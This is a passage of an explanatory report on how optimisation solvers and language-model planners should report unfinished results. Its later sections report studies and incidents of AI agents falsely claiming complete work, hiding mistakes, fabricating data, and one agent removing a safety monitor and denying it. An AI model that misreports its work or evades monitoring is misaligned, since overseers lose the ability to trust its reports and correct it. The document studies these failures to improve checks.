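The planner, however, already has the information. It can count the stops, and branch and bound keeps the lower bound in memory throughout the search. Reporting these facts takes almost no time, whereas the recipient might have to repeat the whole search to recover them. If the producer can prevent a serious mistake with so little effort and nobody else can, the producer should do it.

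### Objections

Large optimisations nearly always stop with some gap, so people may learn nothing new from a label such as "not proven optimal". EirGrid & SONI's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010), a study by the two companies that run the grids on the island of Ireland, compared two solvers on data from 170 trading days. It acknowledges that, because of time limits and gap tolerances, the solutions it compared were always suboptimal.

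This is a good objection to a yes-or-no label, but not to reporting the size of the gap. On a €20 million schedule, closing a 0.1% gap would save at most €20,000, but closing a 5% gap could save €1 million, which may justify another hour of computing. The objection also doesn't apply to missing steps or broken constraints, which are much less common in published plans.

A gap relates only to the objective, so people may mistake a small one for evidence that a plan is safe or fair. In the Irish study, the newer solver found schedules with lower production costs in over 83% of cases, yet market prices and consumers' costs were higher in over 57%. The solver minimised production costs, and a separate calculation set the prices. Reporting only the gap can therefore mislead people even when the number is accurate, so the producer should also report the constraint checks and the missing steps,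 and name the objective that the gap refers to.

Reporting that a result is partial is useful even if people ignore warnings, as research on hospital alarms suggests they do, because other programs can read the information. Suppose a company plans 300 routes a day, of which 240 have an optimality gap below 2%, 57 have a larger gap and 3 leave out a stop. The software can store the details of all 300, hold back the three incomplete routes and show only those to a dispatcher. It couldn't do this if the planner reported all 300 simply as complete.

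The producer's claim about its own result may also be wrong. In the drone tests described earlier, about one in 500 results that the solver reported as solved failed a separate check. A careful producer therefore reports what it checked and how, instead of just calling the result correct. It can also easily report what it hasn't checked.

Finally, honest labels may put a supplier at a disadvantage. If one supplier describes its schedules as "within 4% of the lowest possible cost" and a competitor calls its own "optimised", customers may prefer the competitor, even if it has never calculated a bound. The argument above does not include this disadvantage. Customers can reduce it by requiring the same information from every supplier.

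### Why the solver stopped and what it found

Software makes the rule easier to follow if it reports why the solver stopped separately from what it found. *Solutions*, a manual page for JuMP, a language that works with many solvers, describes a status for each. The termination status "OPTIMAL" means that the solver found the best solution and proved it. "LOCALLY_SOLVED" means that no similar solution is better, but a very different one might be. "TIME_LIMIT" gives only the reason the solver stopped, so the program has to check the other status to determine whether there is a usable plan.

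MOSEK's *Accessing the solution*, the documentation for a commercial solver, makes the same distinction. It treats reaching a time limit as an ordinary event, not an error, and tells programmers to check the solution's status next.

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists a single code for each outcome, which can be misread. Gurobi uses "SUBOPTIMAL" only when the solver cannot meet its optimality tolerances, not for every feasible plan without a proof of optimality. If time runs out first, the code is "TIME_LIMIT", whether or not the solver has a plan. This confused at least one user, szx (2015), who asked *Does the status code SUBOPTIMAL in gurobi mean IloAlgorithm::Status::Feasible in cplex?* The reply explained that the codes are mutually exclusive and that a separate count shows how many solutions the solver has found.

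An earlier section described four kinds of unfinished output. A program also has to distinguish them from finished searches, including those that end in a proof that no plan exists:

| Why the solver stopped | What it has | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|
| It met its own test for being finished | A feasible plan and a bound close to its cost | Optimal within the stated tolerance |
| Time limit | A feasible plan and a bound | Feasible, with the stated gap |
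| Time limit | No plan | No plan found so far |
| It ruled out every possibility | A proof | No plan exists |

Reporting that no route exists when the planner only timed out also presents an unfinished search as a finished one. A rescue team that believes the report may call off its trip when it could have run the planner again. Google's routing software has separate codes for the two outcomes.

Solvers may also change the problem to find a solution, as California's market software does when it relaxes a constraint. IBM's *Solution Status Codes by Number in the CPLEX Callable Library (C API)* lists separate codes for solutions that are optimal for a relaxed problem. Without these codes, a plan that breaks one of the original constraints could carry the same label as one that satisfies them all.

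### How a careless check hides the difference

Even when the software distinguishes these outcomes, a programmer can lose the distinction with a single test, usually one that checks only whether the solver returned something.

The Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL) finds collision-free paths for robots. It labels a path "exact" if it reaches the goal and "approximate" if it stops short. But when a program converts this status to true or false, both count as true. A robot that has to reach a charging station might therefore follow a path that ends 2 metres away and run out of power there.

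According to OMPL, the library records whether each solution is approximate and how far it ends from the goal, so a report can distinguish a partial path from a complete one. A path marked exact can still be much longer than necessary.

A software update can turn a harmless shortcut into a fault. In June 2018, OMPL added approximate solutions to two more planners, PRM and RRTConnect. Before then, a program that checked only whether the planner's result was true or false could have worked correctly with those planners. After the update, the same check could accept a path that didn't reach the goal, although nobody had changed the program.

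MoveIt, a widely used package for planning robot-arm movements, has a similar weakness. A programmer can ask it to move a gripper in straight lines through a series of points. If it cannot compute the whole path, it returns the part it has and the fraction completed. The ROS source code for an older version logs the percentage of the path it followed, then sets the error code to "SUCCESS". The current ROS message format still keeps the fraction and the error code in separate fields.

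Suppose a robot has to glue a 50-centimetre seam and MoveIt returns the error code "SUCCESS" with a fraction of 0.6. A program that checks only the error code would glue 30 centimetres and leave the other 20 open. "SUCCESS" is accurate if it means that the calculation ended without an error, but a programmer can easily take it to mean that the path is complete. The robot's program should also check that the fraction is 1 before the arm moves.

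Optimisation software can also make a partial result look complete. By default, JuMP's standard check accepts local as well as global optima, and a sample program in the manual prints "Solution is optimal" for both. Another JuMP function tests whether the solver has returned any values. A reply in the forum thread *About JuMP.is_solved_and_feasible* calls the documentation's use of this function misleading, because the values may break the constraints.

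The numeric values of the status codes can also cause errors. Many programming languages treat zero as false and every other number as true. In one part of OR-Tools, the code for a proven optimum is zero, for historical reasons according to a comment quoted in *or-tools ResultStatus Question*. A program that tests whether this code is true would therefore reject an optimal plan. In Google's routing software, zero means that the solver hasn't run yet, and 6 means that it has proved no solution exists. The same test would treat that proof as a success.

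Designers can make it harder to mistake a partial plan for a complete one by giving the two different types in the program. For example, a robot's controller could accept only a "complete path", so a programmer who wanted to use a partial one would have to convert it deliberately. A colleague reading the code could then see the conversion and question it.

### When the Irish market could publish a result

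Electricity markets need rules for unfinished results because a schedule determines what companies earn and pay. The *Market Operator Solver Policy* (2013) set such rules for the wholesale market on the island of Ireland. The market operator, SEMO, normally used Lagrangian relaxation, the older scheduling method described in the first section, and kept a branch-and-bound solver as a backup.

SEMO ran the backup if the main solver failed, if the price rose above €500 per megawatt-hour, or if the calculated price hit its cap of €1,000 or its floor of −€100. The backup had 300 seconds. If its solution was suboptimal and enough time remained before the publication deadline, SEMO could try again with 600 seconds.

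A price at the cap or floor was itself a warning. If nobody had bid at that level, the schedule had broken a constraint, for example by producing less electricity than the market needed. If the backup's schedule broke no such constraint, SEMO had to publish it instead, whatever it cost. In other cases the choice depended on cost, proof and price:

| Production cost of the backup's schedule | Did the solver report it as optimal? | Did it remove the extreme price? | Schedule that SEMO published |
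|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Yes | Either | Backup |
| Lower | No | Yes | Backup |
| Lower | No | No | Main |
| Equal or higher | Either | Either | Main |

The third row is questionable. Suppose the main solver's schedule cost €2 million and the backup solver's cost €1.98 million but had not been proved optimal. SEMO would publish the more expensive schedule, on the grounds that without a proof the results did not clearly show the cheaper one to be better. But the market's stated objective was to minimise production cost, and anyone could compare the two costs. A proof of optimality would show how much a third schedule could save, but it isn't needed to choose between these two.

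The policy did have the advantage of being predictable. Staff who followed it exactly could publish without a manager's approval, so nobody could choose a solver after seeing which companies would benefit.

The policy defined "optimal" by the solver's messages. According to the earlier Irish study of 2010, the backup stopped once it reached a gap tolerance, so a schedule it reported as optimal may only have been within that tolerance. Whenever SEMO used the backup's schedule, it also had to publish a notice within one working day, so the market knew which solver had produced the result, but the policy didn't require SEMO to publish the gap. If neither solver produced a valid schedule in time, SEMO had to declare "administered settlement", a separate procedure.

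### Certificates that others can check

A recipient who doubts that a plan is optimal can ask for a certificate, which is information that lets them verify the claim without repeating the search. Anyone can check that a plan is feasible by putting its numbers into the constraints. Optimality is harder to check because the proof has to cover every other possible plan.

For problems with only continuous quantities and linear constraints, the proof can be very short. JuMP's manual includes a small example that amounts to choosing x and y to minimise the cost

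12x + 20y,

where x is at least 0, y is at most 1, 7x + 12y is at least 120 and 6x + 8y is at least 100. The solver returns x ≈ 15.43 and y = 1, at a cost of about 205.14. It also returns a multiplier of 12/7 for the constraint 7x + 12y ≥ 120. Multiplying both sides of that constraint by 12/7 gives

12x + 20.571y ≥ 205.714.

The left-hand side is the cost plus 0.571y. Since y is at most 1, every plan must cost at least 205.714 − 0.571 = 205.143. The solver's plan costs exactly that much, so it is optimal. A reader can check this with a calculator, without knowing how the solver works.

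The direction of rounding matters in such a proof. If the reader rounds the multiplier down to 1.714, the same steps still give a valid bound of 205.112 on the minimum cost, with a gap of only 0.015%. The proof fails if the reader rounds up to 1.715, because the left-hand side then contains 12.005x, which is more than the 12x in the cost.

A certificate can also show that no complete plan exists. In Google's delivery example, the 16 sites need 70 units of goods, and the four vehicles can carry 60. At least 10 units must go undelivered, and no site needs more than 8, so the vehicles must skip at least two sites. More computing time could not have changed that.

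Problems with yes-or-no choices usually need much longer certificates, because the proof has to cover every branch of the search. Suppose the incumbent costs 105. A solver can prove it optimal by showing that every plan with a certain power station on costs at least 105 and every plan with it off costs at least 107. Thirty stations have about a billion on-off combinations. The solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but the certificate must include a bound for each group.

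Researchers are developing solvers that record their reasoning steps in a proof log, which a separate and much simpler program can check. *Interactions in Constraint Optimization* (Fazekas, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar that included work on proof logging as a way to make solvers trustworthy. Another talk presented results from fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically generated problems to expose its bugs. Fuzzing can reveal faults in a solver, but a checked proof shows that a particular answer is right even if the solver has faults elsewhere.

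A solver that stops early can provide a certificate for the bound it has reached, so a recipient can verify a 3% gap as rigorously as a claim of optimality. However, these proofs apply only to the problem the solver received, so the certificate would still pass every check if someone had entered the wrong demand for a site.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a power company's scheduling program reaches its time limit with a gap of 0.1%. If the gap tolerance was set to 0.01%, the solver reports that it reached the time limit. If the tolerance had been 0.1%, the solver would have finished normally and reported the same schedule as optimal. The schedule and the bound are identical in both cases, so the status code alone is not enough to describe the result. It is accurate to call the schedule "feasible, and within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost" in either case, but not "the cheapest schedule".

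The control room hardly needs an alert about such a small gap. A power station's owner may care more, because schedules with almost the same total cost can give an individual station very different earnings, as the New England comparison in the first section showed. The company can store the gap with every schedule and show it to owners who want to challenge a decision.

A heuristic, a quick method with no guarantee of finding the best answer, may provide no bound at all. Suppose one produces a 64-kilometre delivery route that meets every constraint. The software should record the gap as unknown, rather than as zero or a blank that someone might read as zero. The company can truthfully call the route "the shortest of the 10,000 we tried" or "8% shorter than last week's", but not "the shortest route".

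The company may be able to add a crude bound with little computation. The vehicle has to leave every place on the route once, and each time it must travel at least as far as the nearest other place. If these shortest distances add up to 40 kilometres, no route can be shorter than 40 kilometres. The gap is then at most (64 − 40) / 64 = 37.5%. This guarantee is weak, but much more informative than the word "optimised".

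The route that covers nine of ten patients is the hardest case, because people could reasonably call it a good plan. It may be the best use of the van, and cancelling it would leave all ten patients without oxygen. The van should leave on time, with a status record that makes the missing delivery obvious:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem solved | Oxygen deliveries for 9 March, order list from 7:30 |
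| Why the solver stopped | Time limit of 60 seconds, at 7:41 |
| Required steps | 9 of 10 deliveries. Missing: patient 7 |
| Reason for the missing step | Unknown. The solver found no ten-stop route but did not prove that none exists |
| Constraints | A separate program confirmed the van's capacity, the driver's hours and all nine delivery times |
| Distance | 64 km |
| Objective | 164 points: 64 for distance and 100 for the missed delivery |
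| Bound and gap | No plan can score below 70 points, so the gap is 57% |
| Not checked | Road closures after 7:30 |
| Decision needed | Arrange a delivery for patient 7 before 8:00 |

The dispatcher needs to see the missing delivery and the decision first. Most of the other fields are for software and for anyone who investigates a complaint later. The 57% gap would be particularly misleading on its own. Most of it comes from the 100-point penalty for patient 7, so it doesn't mean that the van is driving twice as far as necessary.

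As with a fallback notice, the reason a result is incomplete affects what to do next. Here another five minutes of computing might produce a ten-stop route, but if the cylinders needed more space than the van had, the dispatcher would have to find a second vehicle. If the record gave only "9 of 10", the dispatcher would have to guess why the tenth stop was missing.

The first field ties the record to one version of the orders. Similarly, JuMP normally clears a problem's old status if a program changes the problem after solving it, and the solver must run again to produce a new one. Without such a safeguard, someone could add an eleventh patient at 7:45 and still see yesterday's or this morning's reassuring status next to the new list.

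The record also has to stay with the route when it moves from the planner to the dispatcher's screen and the driver's phone. If one program copies only the addresses, the driver receives nine stops and no sign that there should be ten. AI agents create the same problem in ordinary language when they report unfinished tasks as done, which the next section covers.

If the dispatcher books a taxi for patient 7 at 7:50, the plan for the day covers all ten deliveries. The company can then truthfully tell its staff that every patient has a delivery arranged, but not that the plan is the cheapest one.

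## Language-model planners that run out of time or tokens

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People can use it as a planner by describing a task in ordinary language and asking for a plan. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps are often much longer in total than the answer. A model that can also use tools, for example to search a timetable or book a taxi, is called an agent.

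Three kinds of limit can cut off such a planner:

| Limit | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Reasoning with no plan, or a plan that breaks off halfway |
| Time | The same, but how far the model gets depends on the hardware and how busy it is |
| Tool calls | Some actions carried out and others not, such as a booked train but no hotel |

Branch and bound usually has an incumbent and a lower bound when it stops. A language model's reasoning may mention several possible plans, but they have not been checked, and there is no record of which is best and no bound on how much better another plan could be.

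A designer can add some of this from outside. The model writes a complete draft early and then tries to improve it, while a separate program checks each draft and stores the best one that passes. For ten oxygen deliveries with a cap of 5,000 tokens, this might produce:

| Tokens written | Draft | Check | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 stops, 60 km | Fails: patient 7 is missing | None |
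| 2,500 | 10 stops, 74 km | Passes | 74 km |
| 4,000 | 10 stops, 66 km | Fails: patient 3's delivery is late | 74 km |
| 5,000 | Cut off while writing | No complete draft | 74 km |

The combination behaves like an anytime algorithm from 2,500 tokens onwards. But the drafts use up tokens, and the optimality gap is unknown unless another program calculates a lower bound.

A cap on tokens does not enforce a deadline. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that the time needed for a given number of tokens depends on the model's configuration and the computers running it. The planner therefore still needs a separate timer, as does a solver with an iteration limit.

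The same paper separates three outcomes under a token cap: a right answer, a wrong answer and no finished answer. The recorded length of a run is the smaller of the cap and the number of tokens the model would need, so a run that needed 7,000 tokens under a cap of 5,000 is recorded as 5,000 tokens and "unfinished". Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unfinished, while the second gets 35 wrong and leaves 5 unfinished. Both score 60%, but a higher cap could raise the first model's score to as much as 90% and the second's to at most 65%.

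### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, recorded each model's reasoning as it solved a problem without interruption. They then cut the reasoning off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made the model continue from there. The problems came from a set of programming tasks and three sets of mathematics questions, including the AIME, a hard American school competition. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which all have openly available weights.

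In the first experiment, the researchers ended the models' reasoning early and required an answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning completed, much as it would for an anytime algorithm. For most of the models, interruptions made almost no difference on the easiest AIME problems. They lowered accuracy most on problems of medium difficulty, because the models often failed the hardest ones even with unlimited reasoning.

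But after an early interruption on a hard problem, the models sometimes continued to reason inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning went into code comments. If an answer normally takes 500 tokens and the computer produces 50 a second, a tenfold increase lengthens the wait from 10 seconds to 100. A planner with a deadline therefore needs a separate cap on answer length, and that cap may cut off the plan.

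In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model to answer faster but let it go on reasoning. On easy problems this worked well. On hard ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. They counted a case as panic if the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it had left. For GPT-OSS-20B on the AIME problems, the rates were:

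| Reasoning completed before the request | Panic rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 18.8% |
| 70% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 4.6% |

Panic reduced accuracy by up to 30%, so a planner prompted to "hurry up" may do worse than one that continues normally until a fixed cut-off.

The third experiment changed the task midway. For example, a programming problem first gave the range of a jury's scores as 0 to y, and an update corrected it to 1 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. In roughly 80% of the resulting errors, the model treated the update as doubtful and continued with the old version of the problem. The researchers added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the update came from the user and that the model had verified this. This prevented such errors on the easier mathematics problems but helped only partly on the AIME and programming problems.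 The same sentence might also make a model accept a false update, so a designer would first have to check where the update came from.

### Whether newer models behave better

Larger models did not solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less reasoning than the 20-billion-parameter version but panicked more often, in 53% of cases compared with 31%. Nemotron-3-Nano, a newer model, also panicked and leaked. Training a model to reason briefly isn't an obvious remedy either. When Wu and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to reason in short notes, its panic rate on the AIME problems rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

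The researchers could not test leading commercial models properly, because the companies do not let outsiders edit a model's reasoning while it runs. Instead, they switched off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had it reason in its visible answer. All three failures appeared, but this set-up made the model much weaker than usual. It is therefore uncertain how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to interruption. Their high scores on uninterrupted problems are weak evidence, because several models in the study also scored well until they were interrupted.

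### Training for an answer at any cut-off

Ordinary training rewards a reasoning model for its answer at the end of a long budget, so the model has no reason to make its half-finished reasoning useful. Training for anytime reasoning instead maximises the average result over many budgets. Suppose two models have these chances of a correct answer:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
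| 1,000 | 0% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 75% |
| Average | 22.5% | 61.25% |

Training with only the full budget would favour model A, which is the better choice if the planner always gets 8,000 tokens. Model B has the better average across budgets. As with contract algorithms, being able to stop at any time means giving up some performance at the full budget.

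*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes AnytimeReasoner, a method that cuts the model's reasoning off at a randomly chosen budget during training. A separately trained summariser turns the unfinished reasoning into an answer, and the program rewards the model if the answer is correct. The program compares each reward with the average for the same budget, so the model isn't penalised for the difficulty of short budgets. The method outperformed GRPO, a standard training method, on both interrupted and complete reasoning. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) argues that treating each budget separately wastes information, because results at one budget help predict results at another.

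This training needs answers that a program can mark, and plans are harder to mark than arithmetic answers. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at a series of checkpoints, asks for a trip itinerary each time and scores the share of constraints that the itinerary satisfies. An itinerary that meets nine of ten constraints scores 0.9, even if the one it breaks is that the traveller must reach the station before the train leaves. The score can therefore rise without the model having a feasible plan. An engineer would also need to know how often the itinerary satisfies every constraint at each checkpoint.

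### Agents that declare unfinished work done

Language-model agents also stop before finishing their work when no limit forces them to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payment service before its release. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The study compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

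Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 it left the gap unmentioned, and in only 152 did it admit that the review was incomplete. The models differed considerably:

| Model (100 runs each) | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
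|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 made few false claims but usually did not report the gap, so counting only false statements would make it look the most honest of the five.

The researchers had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to share the work with subagents (helper agents that it starts itself). Requiring subagents increased coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

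Developers have found the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the system cards, or published test reports, for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges in the cards that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

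Evidence from everyday use is less controlled but shows what the mistakes look like. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 false claims, 69.3% of those it found, as overstatements of what the work achieved. In 110 of them the agent had left a requirement unfinished. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the person who asked for them did not receive them. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described online, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged while reporting otherwise. People post about failures more than successes, so this percentage does not measure how often agents misreport their work.

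### Error, overclaiming and concealment

False reports can have different causes, which call for different remedies. An agent might report that its route covers all ten patients when it covers only nine.

- It is an error if the agent had no evidence of the gap, perhaps because the order list it received contained only nine names and a wrong total.
- It is overclaiming if the agent's own record shows nine stops. This is the definition that Smyth and colleagues use, and it requires no judgement about intent.
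- It is deliberate concealment if the agent registered the missing stop and wrote its report so that nobody would notice.

Comparing the report with the record distinguishes the first two. Establishing concealment requires further evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent plans to hide the gap, or an attempt to alter the record. Long tasks complicate the comparison because software may remove the earlier part of a conversation that has become too long for the model to process, and the agent may then report on work whose record it can no longer see.

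Some recent cases look more serious than overclaiming. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company described an agent that had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. These incidents show that concealment can happen, but not what share of false reports it explains. That share can't be determined from the 409 false claims in the file reviews either, because the researchers deliberately left intent out.

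Training may produce both errors and deliberate misreporting. If a grader rewards work that looks finished, a model can learn to make unfinished work look finished, with or without anything resembling an intention to deceive. The cause makes no difference to the person waiting for oxygen, but it matters to the engineer because a better record helps with errors and may not stop an agent that alters the record.

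### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that claimed to have read a file it never opened would clearly violate this value. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

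An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific about unfinished work. It instructed the model to say explicitly when it cannot fulfil an instruction and then attempt the rest, or decline if there is no way to proceed. For the oxygen deliveries, that means providing the nine-stop route and naming the missing patient. The same version ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its example of a hard mathematics problem, a model that tries several approaches and admits failure has "minor issues", while one that gives a confident wrong solution commits a violation. The ranking doesn't cover a plan that is correct but incomplete, so the rule about unfulfilled instructions is more useful for planners.

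Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also contrasted the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution, published in January 2026, includes being honest about what one did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. It says that handing over a deliberately weakened result as if it were a full effort is a form of dishonesty, and that plainly reporting that a task can't be done as specified is better than getting round a safeguard to produce a result.

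Both documents therefore support the general rule against presenting partial results as complete, but the file reviews show that models' behaviour can fall far short of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026 it introduced tests that measure how well they follow it, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

### Whether a model's own report is enough

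Asking the model what it left out is the simplest remedy, but the answers were unreliable when Smyth and colleagues instructed each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Across all twelve models, the agents admitted no gap in 988 runs, yet 622 of those reviews (63%) were incomplete.

Training can improve such reports. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists every instruction and constraint that the answer should satisfy, how well it satisfies each one and anything that was unclear. A second model rewards the confession for being complete and accurate. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is much better than most of the results above, although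 the tasks were different. A planner that makes 1,000 plans a day with the same rate of hidden failures would still release 44 faulty plans a day without a warning.

Where an external check exists, it is usually better than relying on the model's own report. A program can check that a route includes ten patients far more reliably than a model can, and its result doesn't depend on how confident the report sounds. But the check has to examine the plan or its effects. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the actual state of the software they were using. On a set of tasks with everyday apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly announced completion. Other language models asked to judge the agents' success tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of it, so a second model that reads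 only the first one's report is a poor substitute for checking the database.

External checks also have gaps. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place had passed all 225 tests, because none of them checked where the work ended up. In the file reviews, a program could confirm that an agent had seen a line of a file, but not that the agent had understood it.

The model's report can help with these gaps by listing assumptions and ambiguities that no one may have thought to test, so it is worth combining with the checks. A failed check should block a plan regardless of the report, and any missing work listed in the report should also block it until someone has reviewed it. A report that lists no missing work should count as very little evidence that the plan is complete.

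### A slow language model and a fast planner

On a moving vehicle or robot, the checks also have to run much faster than the language model. Designers therefore often pair the model with a conventional planner that can respond in time. The language model interprets the scene, for example by identifying a crowd as a queue that the robot should go round, and the fast planner controls the movement.

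*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes such a system for a robot that moves through city streets:

1. The fast planner continuously proposes several short paths that the robot is physically able to follow.
2. The robot's software sends a camera image with these paths drawn on it to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. It gives each request a number and a timestamp.
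3. The fast planner carries on without waiting for the reply.
4. When the model replies with its choice of path, the software uses the number and timestamp to relate this choice to the paths available now.
5. If there is no valid reply, the robot relies on the fast planner alone and stops conservatively.

The fast planner thus keeps control throughout, and a timeout only removes advice. The difficult case is advice that arrives after the robot has moved on. The paper describes three ways to use the old choice:

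| Method | What the robot does | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Follows the old path if it is still feasible | The reason for choosing it may have gone |
| Match | Takes the current path most similar to the old choice | That path may now be a poor one |
| Fusion | Favours similar paths but still compares all the current ones | The designer has to decide how strongly to favour them |

Suppose the model's advice was to pass a bench on the left. The fast planner now scores the left path 12 and the right path 10, where lower is better. With fusion, a bonus of 3 for following the advice reduces the left path's score to 9, so the robot goes left. If a cyclist then appears on the left and raises that score to 40, the bonus is too small to change the choice and the robot goes right. Matching would still choose the left path, and a separate safety check would have to stop the robot.

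Calling a language model more often can make a planner drive worse. In *ASSCG* (2026), a driving system stores the language model's latest guidance, and the fast planner uses it until the next reply. The paper compares a version that called the language model at every frame of a simulated straight drive with one that called it only at frames 0, 22 and 89. The version with three calls avoided a collision and drove better overall. A single drive doesn't show how often this happens, but a plausible explanation is that the car may keep switching between manoeuvres if each reply differs slightly from the last.

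Stored guidance needs an expiry time. If guidance is based on a five-second-old view of the road, a car moving at 14 metres per second has travelled 70 metres since then. If the model stops responding and the guidance never expires, the fast planner could keep following advice about a junction the car has already passed. The fast planner also needs its own fail-safe trajectory at all times.

Even a good fast planner may lack the understanding that the language model provides. It can avoid a police officer standing in the road without recognising the officer's signal to turn back. If the language model's advice expires in such a situation, the car should slow down or stop where it is safe rather than continue as normal. If hundreds of cars use the same remote language model, an outage could make them all slow down or stop at once, as a lost connection reportedly did to the robotaxis in Wuhan.
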